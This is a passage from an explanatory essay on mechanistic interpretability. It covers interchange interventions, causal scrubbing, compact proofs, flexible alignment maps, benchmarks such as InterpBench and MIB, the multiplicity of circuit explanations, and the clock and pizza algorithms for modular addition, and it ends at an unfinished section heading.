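Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that match the network's output. If the network gives the predicted output for 900 of 1,000 pairs, it scores 90%, and researchers might call the algorithm an approximate abstraction. The choice of pairs affects what the score means, because a unit that does nothing passes whenever the algorithm predicts no change in the output. On a task with yes-or-no answers, guessing scores about 50%.

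A low score is hard to interpret too, because the researcher may have the right algorithm but have matched its variables to the wrong neurons. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of the early methods, in which researchers had to work out which matches to test. Geiger and others later automated part of the search with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space so that copying values along some of the new axes has the effects the algorithm predicts. The rotation matters because a variable may not be held in any single neuron. For example, if one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c, neither holds S, but half their sum equals S.

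### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a proposed algorithm by making changes inside the network that should not affect its behaviour if the algorithm is right. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the method. If a unit holds only a + b, its value on (1, 2, 3) can be replaced with its value on (0, 3, 8), since a + b is 3 in both. The output should stay at 6. If the unit holds b + c instead, the output will be 1 + 11 = 12. Researchers make all the replacements that the hypothesis allows, throughout the network, and give the parts it treats as irrelevant values from randomly chosen inputs. They then see how much of the behaviour remains.

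One way to score the result is by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, a model whose outputs are unrelated to its inputs has a loss of 6, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 3. The hypothesis then recovers (6 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 75%, of the original model's reduction in loss.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports using the method to refine accounts of how two models work. One is a small language model that performs induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "Smith" after "Mary" because "Mary Smith" appeared earlier. The other checks whether brackets balance. The method helps refine a hypothesis because a poor score means that it discards information the model uses, and researchers can scrub one step at a time to find out where.

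A good score is less informative than a bad one. The claim that the unit in the adding network holds a, b and c separately only allows exchanges between runs with identical inputs. Those exchanges change nothing, so the claim scores 100% however the network works. How strongly a high score supports an algorithm therefore depends on how much the algorithm allowed researchers to replace.

### Compact proofs

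Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both test a sample of inputs, so a network could behave differently on untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. They studied one-layer transformers with attention heads but no neurons, trained to output the largest of K numbers.

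The simplest proof is to run every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, which a computer can manage. With ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸. An explanation can make the proof much shorter. Suppose the explanation is that the network attends to the largest number and copies it, and that calculations on the parameters establish three facts:

- the largest number always gets at least 80% of the attention;
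- full attention to a number raises its logit by 10, and partial attention raises it in proportion;
- everything else in the network shifts each logit by at most 1.

The right answer's logit is then at least 8 − 1 = 7 and any other logit is at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the network is right on every input, and proving this doesn't require running it. If the fact about attention held for only 95% of inputs, the proof would count the rest as errors and guarantee an accuracy of at least 95%.

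Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the general method as a program that takes a network's parameters and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. They recommend it for evaluating any causal explanation of a network, whatever method produced the explanation. Running the network on every input gives an exact figure without any understanding, so a tight bound counts in an explanation's favour only if the proof of that bound is also short. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs, and they propose using the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an explanation is.

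If a proof is sound, a false explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because every step has to hold for the actual parameters. A good explanation can also produce a weak guarantee. It usually leaves small errors that follow no pattern, and a worst-case proof has to cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer. If ten parts of a network each leave an error of 0.5, the proof must allow for a total of 5, although ten such errors with random signs would typically add up to only about 1.6. Gross and colleagues call this compounding of "structureless errors" a key obstacle. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the guarantee.

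They also could not shorten the copying part of the proof by much, and their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into the networks. The method is a strict test of an existing explanation, but so far it has mostly been practical for very small models, including some that perform group operations.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is empty if researchers may use any reversible map they like. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

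1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions, though the third can fail in theory. They also prove that, ignoring rounding, the second is almost certain to hold for untrained transformers. If all five conditions hold, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values some input could produce.

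The adding network shows roughly why. Every input has its own activations, so the activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore convert the activations for (4, 5, 6) into the sum 4 + 5 and put 9 in a slot labelled S. After the exchange, the map runs in reverse and has to turn S = 9, along with what it kept from (1, 2, 3), into new activations. It can produce activations that make the later layers output 12, because the third assumption guarantees that some exist. The map has done the adding, and it could have done the same for b + c.

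Sutter and colleagues write in their abstract that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Their theorem applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. But researchers most need a test when several algorithms give the same answers, and other work has found that this is common even in small networks.

Sutter and colleagues tried to train maps, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anybody could find it. One task was to say whether two comparisons, (w = x) and (y = z), have the same truth value, where each letter stands for a list of four numbers. A three-layer network learned to do this with over 99% accuracy. With rotations as the maps, the algorithm that computes both comparisons first scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the network holds the comparisons early on and then combines them. With a more flexible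 map, a small reversible neural network, the score was close to perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, even an untrained network scored over 80%.

The exception was an algorithm that first copies w and then computes the answer from the copy. It scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since further experiments suggested that the network does retain w. So in practice, a flexible map of fixed size doesn't fit every algorithm.

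The second task was the indirect object task, tested on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the 160 and 410 million parameter models learned the task, yet the flexible map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. An untrained model that can't do a task isn't running an algorithm for it, so in these cases the map must have supplied the algorithm. The average interpretability scores of sparse autoencoders had a similar weakness, since random networks could match them.

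### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. A network's layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so a variable stored as a weighted sum is available to the next layer without further calculation. This supports the restriction independently of any alignment score, but it isn't conclusive. Networks can also compute non-linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies with evidence that some features are non-linear, so a linear map could miss them.

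Sutter and colleagues' own results give linear maps some support. The largest Pythia model began to learn the indirect object task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, whereas a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. They are inclined to take this as a sign that the variable is linear, but they say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. The linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

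A linear map can make even a very simple network appear to take a step that it never takes. Suppose a unit u computes a + b + c in a single weighted sum and supplies the output, while another unit, v, computes a + b − c and has no effect on the output. This network never computes a + b on the way to its answer. But half of u + v is a + b, and half of u − v is c. If a researcher keeps the c from (1, 2, 3) and inserts the a + b from (4, 5, 6), u becomes 9 + 3 = 12, and so does the output. The output matches the prediction for every such swap, so the network scores 100%. With a second unused unit, holding b + c − a, an algorithm that adds b + c first would also score 100%.

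This is the dormant-pathway problem that Makelov and colleagues described, and testing the units separately reveals it here too. Copying v alone has no effect, and copying u alone gives 15, the full answer for (4, 5, 6), so the addition has already happened.

Researchers can also test a map on inputs unlike those they used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. A map that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorised them, however the network stores information. The test is worse at detecting a map that performs the computation itself instead of finding it in the network. The flexible maps did generalise to new examples when the training and test examples could share names, and a map that had learned to add would generalise to numbers it had never seen.

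Comparisons with untrained networks don't require a theory of storage either. A score that an untrained network can match is weak evidence of what the trained one learned, whichever map is used. Researchers who use probes have faced the same trade-off between flexibility and accuracy, and some report how accuracy changes as the probe gets more complex. Doing this for alignment maps would at least show readers how much of the score depends on a powerful map. It wouldn't settle how powerful a map to allow, which Sutter and colleagues think has to be decided case by case.

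The best justification for a particular map probably comes from independent evidence about the parts. Kaplan and Craver required a plausible mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction alone doesn't. Biologists could match the sodium conductance in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to a channel because several independent methods had produced evidence for that channel. Researchers could likewise use the heads' parameters, or features that several methods detect, to decide which heads or features correspond to which variables before they look at any alignment score. They then can't adjust the map to fit the algorithm. If the algorithm predicts the effects of new interventions under that map, it is at least a how-plausibly account. An algorithm that fits only under a map trained to make it fit is a how-possibly account.

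### What a correct algorithm has to match

The dispute over maps assumes that a network contains something an algorithm can describe correctly or incorrectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps also match the network's internal steps. For the adding network with the unused units, both orders of addition are behaviourally faithful, but neither is explanatorily faithful.

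Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition compares the intermediate values in an explanation with the network's activations, layer by layer. But a value in the algorithm, such as S = 9, is a single number and an activation is a list of numbers, so someone has to choose how to translate between them. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to make that choice. The definition also needs a standard for "closely match". Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right degree of precision depends on the purpose, and that someone who wants safety guarantees may need a closer match than someone who wants to steer a model. Their definition usefully states what researchers are looking for, but it can't replace a test.

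Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, gives a more general reason to think there is an explanation in the world to find. People use "explanation" both for a text or model and for whatever in the world is responsible for a phenomenon. The flow of ions explained the nerve impulse in the second sense before anyone had written about it. A model is a good explanation partly because it correctly describes what is responsible. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers, so a model in which stress causes them describes only how they might have been caused, even if the model is coherent. Craver's standard, like the phrase "how-actually-enough", leaves room for simplification.

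On this view, an alignment map is part of the researcher's model, not part of the network. If the map does the adding, the model describes the network and the map together, but the network was already producing the answers before the researcher built the map. The adding network with its unused units computes a + b + c in one weighted sum, no matter how well the two-step algorithms score.

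## Trying the tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can check a method by applying it to a system they already understand, as with the adding network, and comparing its results with the known mechanism. If the method gets that mechanism wrong, it provides only weak evidence about unknown ones.

These trials also show how often a method picks out parts that don't belong. Suppose 5% of a network's connections belong to the circuit for some behaviour, and a method picks out 90% of them. If it also picks out 10% of the other connections, about 32% of its picks are correct. If it instead picks out 60% of the others, only about 7% of its picks are correct. Researchers can measure these rates only if they already know the circuit.

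When a test does well on a known system, that is evidence it will work on the systems researchers want to explain only to the extent that the two are similar. This is a problem because people mostly understand systems they designed, and nobody chose the mechanisms in brains or trained networks.

### A microprocessor running video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulation could run the original games for the Atari console, which used an almost identical chip. Engineers understand this processor at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its stored values or sends a signal out. Transistors make up logic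 gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up the arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording therefore knew what a good explanation would look like.

Jonas and Kording (2017) treated three games running on a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. They "lesioned" each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the processor could still draw each game's first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Lesioning any of the rest, about 45% of the transistors, made no difference.

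Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors, because each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that isn't specific to any game. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 from one column to the next during addition, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first frame. Disabling the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong. Donkey Kong can't start without the transistor, but the experiment didn't test what the transistor does, and a fourth game might need it too. The list of 186 might also have been different if Jonas and Kording had forced the transistors off instead of on, just as a circuit's faithfulness depends on the type of ablation.

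Recordings were no more informative. Jonas and Kording compared how often transistors switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel, much as physiologists compare a neuron's firing with what an animal sees. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses, although none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting brightness. Jonas and Kording also used an algorithm to summarise the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these closely followed the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are important, but finding them didn't show how the processor computes anything.

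Another method tests whether past activity in one region predicts later activity in another, and successful prediction is treated as a sign of influence. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold values temporarily, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But it also falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Researchers needed the wiring diagram to tell which results were correct.

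Jonas and Kording suggest improvements in their discussion. If they had made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation, they would have learned more about that operation from the lesions. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They think a correct hypothesis about the structure would have been fairly easy to test. The study is therefore mainly evidence against expecting standard analyses of a complicated behaviour to reveal a mechanism. It doesn't show that intervention is uninformative when a researcher has a specific hypothesis and a task suited to testing it.

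This reply leaves open where the hypothesis comes from. The idea of an adder comes from engineering, and biologists have often borrowed schemas from similar cases, but a brain may contain steps that resemble nothing anyone has described. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor and that generalising requires care, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. The chip has one type of transistor and behaves the same way each time, and experimenters can measure and change everything in it.

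### Building an algorithm into a network

A transformer with a known algorithm more closely resembles the networks that researchers want to explain. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a program that converts readable code into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can, for example, write a procedure that counts how often a letter has appeared, compile it, and see whether their methods recover it. According to *Tracr*, such models are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained ones, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

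Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that the compiled networks look very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features share neurons in superposition. A method could do well on them by exploiting these properties and then fail on an ordinary network.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained networks to contain a chosen algorithm. They decided in advance which attention head or block of neurons should hold each variable, then applied interchange interventions during training and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the algorithm's prediction.

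Earlier researchers had used this kind of training, but it left other parts of the network free to affect the answer. For example, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 with one of its three nodes could pass every test on that node while the other two still influenced the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of parts outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained each of their main networks until it passed every test of both kinds on inputs held back from training.

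InterpBench contains 86 such networks. Of these, 85 implement small programs compiled with Tracr, and one implements a simplified version of the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues compared some of the InterpBench networks with their compiled versions and with ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. In their main example, the spread of weights in the InterpBench network was much closer to the ordinary network's than the spread in the compiled network was. On 11 tasks, they also ablated the parts that a circuit-finding method had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. The InterpBench networks' accuracy tracked the ordinary networks' more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

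These networks are still much simpler than a language model. Each performs one small task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Training also forced each variable into a location that the researchers chose, whereas an ordinary network may spread a variable over many heads. The answer key records which part of the network holds each variable, but not how the weights inside that part calculate it.

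Gupta and colleagues compared five automatic methods of finding a circuit on 16 of the networks. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which heads and blocks to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison of the two on other networks was much less conclusive. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch from the network's gradients instead of performing each patch, did badly. A version that averages the estimates over several steps between two inputs was a strong competitor to ACDC.

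### A benchmark with one answer key

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks and models. The tasks include indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The models are four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and one small network trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task.

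One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance, and Mueller and colleagues build circuits of different sizes from the top-ranked connections. In the ordinary models, they measure each circuit's faithfulness, where 0 means the circuit does no better than a fully ablated network and 1 means it matches the full network. They then average the distance from 1 over all sizes. If circuits of every size had a faithfulness of 0.8, the average distance would be 0.2.

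In the small network, they can compare the ranking with the true circuit. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Gap from the full model, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Ranking of connections in the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
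| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaged over steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| The same, averaged over steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that averaging over steps between inputs works best overall. That is fair for the ordinary models, but the methods rank differently in the two columns. Patching every connection gave the smallest gap on GPT-2 small but the worst ranking of the known circuit, worse even than a random ranking. Mean ablation gave a much larger gap than taking values from another input, but a slightly better ranking.

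This may be partly because the benchmark ablates by taking values from another input, which Mueller and colleagues say should favour methods that do the same. They also ran the full patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and note that changing one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The result shows that a method can find faithful circuits in one model and rank the true connections badly in another, even on the same task, but one small network can't establish which method is best.

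The benchmark's other part uses interchange interventions to score methods for locating a variable. Mueller and colleagues propose, for example, that a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. In Gemma-2 2B, interventions on the position variable using distributed alignment search produced the predicted output 77% of the time, averaged over layers. The figure was 63% for selected single neurons and 51% for selected latents from a sparse autoencoder. Across tasks, the latents were generally no better than neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it fits its directions to the proposed algorithm, whereas the other methods only choose among existing directions.

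Nobody knows the true algorithm in these ordinary models, so low scores are hard to interpret. Every method scored close to chance at locating a "carry the one" variable in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't detect.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for new methods entered by other teams. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when it resampled the data. This reduced the gap on GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02, but on Llama 3.1's multiple-choice task the team's gap was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best existing method. Another team combined several rankings and did best on a measure that gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer. It scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small, where 1 would match the full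 model, so its circuits typically favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does. None of the new methods has a score for the network with the known circuit, so these gains don't show that anyone is getting better at finding true circuits.

In Llama 3.1, a more flexible map raised the average score for locating the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can find variables the model doesn't have, and Arad and colleagues repeat this warning and call for more controls. A simpler version of the map also reached 70%, so the gain didn't require the extra flexibility, which is mildly reassuring.

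### Counting every explanation of a small network

A benchmark tests whether a method finds the right answer, but the usual criteria may also accept many wrong ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough to try nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

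Researchers looking for an explanation can first find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification, or first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network, as in causal abstraction.

For the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose values were consistent with its activations. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts activations above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if she sets the threshold at 1.5. Later gates need labels that fit this choice, and several often do. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543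 in total.

For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tested two ways of computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. They searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values and scored them with interchange interventions. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

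They then repeated the searches on many networks, changing the size, the number of tasks and the training.

| Change | Interpretations found circuit-first | Placements found algorithm-first |
|---|---|---|
| Widening the hidden layers from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Training on more logic gates at once | Fell, up to four gates | Fell, up to four gates |
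| Adding noise to the training inputs | Average rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Training to a lower error | More than at the loosest error limit, then little change | Slightly fewer algorithms fitted at very low error |

As Méloux and colleagues widened the networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one valid circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that included most of the network. Noise roughly halved the number of working circuits, from an average of 52 to 29, but each circuit had many more interpretations. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

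A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. If any circuit works in the earlier layers, the whole network has at least that many. This suggests the problem doesn't disappear with more realistic data. Language models are much larger, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also do far more tasks, which may reduce it. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

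### How different the explanations are

The totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, so two circuits could differ by one harmless connection. Some interpretations are also nearly identical. An appendix lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size, and the first two differ only in the final gate. One labels it "not P" and the other "Q but not P", where P and Q are the values the gate receives. The two labels predict different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. A researcher could choose between them by setting both values to 0 and looking at the output.

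In the same network, only four of 56 ways of writing XOR passed the algorithm-first test. All four start by checking whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, so they substantially agree about the mechanism.

The main result still holds, because in the first XOR network two algorithms with different intermediate steps both got perfect scores. It also counts more heavily against the circuit-first search, which never changed anything inside the intact network. Running a circuit alone shows that its parts are enough to produce the answer, but neither this nor labelling their activations afterwards shows that they produce it when the other neurons are present.

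### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues ask whether any of this matters if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. They don't insist on a single answer. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions, so an engineer can use one and ignore the other.

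Méloux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the dispute over dormant pathways, where one reply to Makelov and colleagues was that the disputed patches still let researchers predict and change the output. They consider the dispute resolved once each side states its goal. This seems right for somebody who only wants to change the model's answer, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know how the model reaches that answer when nobody is patching it.

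Prediction and control are also stricter standards than they may seem. All 85 XOR circuits predict the network's output, but so does the definition of XOR, so predicting the output doesn't require knowing a circuit. To control the intact network, a researcher has to know which neurons to change, and changing a circuit that works alone may not control the output if other neurons also supply the answer. Explanations that passed the interchange tests have a better claim to be useful, because researchers successfully controlled the network in those tests, though only with the kinds of change they tried.

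For those who do want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest is enough, because a completely different explanation may need only one more neuron. They suggest stricter forms of causal abstraction, under which an explanation would have to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. The additional training in InterpBench enforces something similar by penalising any influence from outside the circuit. Méloux and colleagues also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do.

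If two explanations differ only on combinations of values that never occur in ordinary use, a researcher may therefore not need to choose between them. The choice could matter after somebody edits the network, because the edit might produce those combinations. The researcher can't tell this from either explanation's score, so she has to compare what they predict for the change she plans to make.

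## Rival explanations of how networks do arithmetic

Méloux and colleagues used a computer to search for rival explanations of their logic-gate networks. For networks that do arithmetic, different research groups have published rival explanations and then tested one another's, in one case on the same trained network.

### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition starts again from 0 whenever the total reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. A 12-hour clock works like this, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Similarly, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7, because 8 is one more than 7.

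In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until, after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

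On their account, the network treats each number as an angle. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Here w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The attention heads and neurons then add the angles with a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

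and its partner for the sine. Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). This is largest for the right answer, because a + b − c is then either 0 or the modulus, and the angle is a whole number of turns.

For modulus 7, with a = 3, b = 5 and w = 2π/7, the scores are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(a+b−c)) | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

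The runners-up, 0 and 2, are next to 1 on the circle. With 113 numbers and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose one of them. The network instead adds cosines for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which put neighbouring numbers far apart on most of the circles. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number one above it would score about −2.

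Nanda and colleagues found waves at five frequencies throughout the network, in the embeddings, the attention weights, the neurons and the logits. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. The output weights depended almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along each direction, the predicted wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

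Ablations supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, so whatever else the network had learned mostly hurt its performance. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

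The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training with only the five frequencies. That score began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

This is enough for a how-actually account of what the neurons pass on to the logits. There was less evidence about how the network turns separate waves in a and b into a wave in a + b. Nanda and colleagues described 433 of the 512 neurons well with formulas that include products of the waves, and replacing the neurons with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But they had no rival formula to compare these with.

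### Averaging the two points

To use the trigonometric formula, a network has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. Attention heads can do this because a head's weights can depend on one number while it carries information about the other. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a similar transformer to add modulo 59, but kept its attention weights the same for every input. The heads could then only add the two embeddings, yet the network still learned the task.

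Zhong and colleagues proposed that this network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line at angle w(a+b)/2, so the line it falls on gives the sum, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The neurons then have to double the angle. They can do this without multiplying waves, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of neurons can easily compute an absolute value. The logit for c comes out at roughly

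|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because it finds which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. They call the algorithm that adds angles the clock algorithm.

The two formulas differ only in the factor that depends on a − b. Four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7 show its effect on the score of the right answer:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
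| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Both algorithms choose the right answer, because the extra factor shrinks the scores of all the candidates equally. In the pizza algorithm, though, the right answer's lead is smaller when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, so noise is more likely to overturn it. On a 12-hour clock face, the pizza algorithm fails completely for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle. The dependence on a − b doesn't help the network add, but, like the by-products that physiologists looked for in the nerve, it helps distinguish the two mechanisms because only one produces it.

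Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the two inputs. They divided the spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference by their spread among all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is lower when the dependence is stronger. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for an ordinary one. They also measured how much a small change to each embedding would alter a logit. The responses to a and b should match if the network averages the embeddings, but generally not if it multiplies them, because the effect of changing a then depends on b. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

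They then intervened by keeping only the part of the embeddings that forms one circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 33% overall, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected if it uses the pizza algorithm. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b, and with three circles it got every pair right.

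For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The clock formula can explain this much even when it is wrong. Over a full turn, |cos| averages 2/π and cos² averages 1/2, so in a perfect pizza network the clock formula would explain (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or 81%, of the variance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports this figure for artificial data, and finds that the pizza formula also explains 81% of the variance in a perfect clock. The paper uses a better test, adding the pizza terms to the clock formula and measuring how much more variance they explain. On artificial pizza data, they explain another 19 percentage points. On networks trained for the paper to add modulo 31, the gain was never more than 0.12 points, about what noise would produce.

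By that standard, the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported was too high for a network using only the pizza algorithm, although nobody had described that algorithm at the time.

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained networks whose attention was part-way between fixed and learned. The networks switched from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched only at stronger attention. Some may have used a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. These results cover only the networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of the deeper ones. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and neither algorithm explains how they add.

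The pizza algorithm is close to a how-actually account of the fixed-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied in most detail. Its specific predictions about the network's mistakes came true when the researchers altered the embeddings. The neurons double the angle, but in a more complicated way than the formula with two absolute values describes.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

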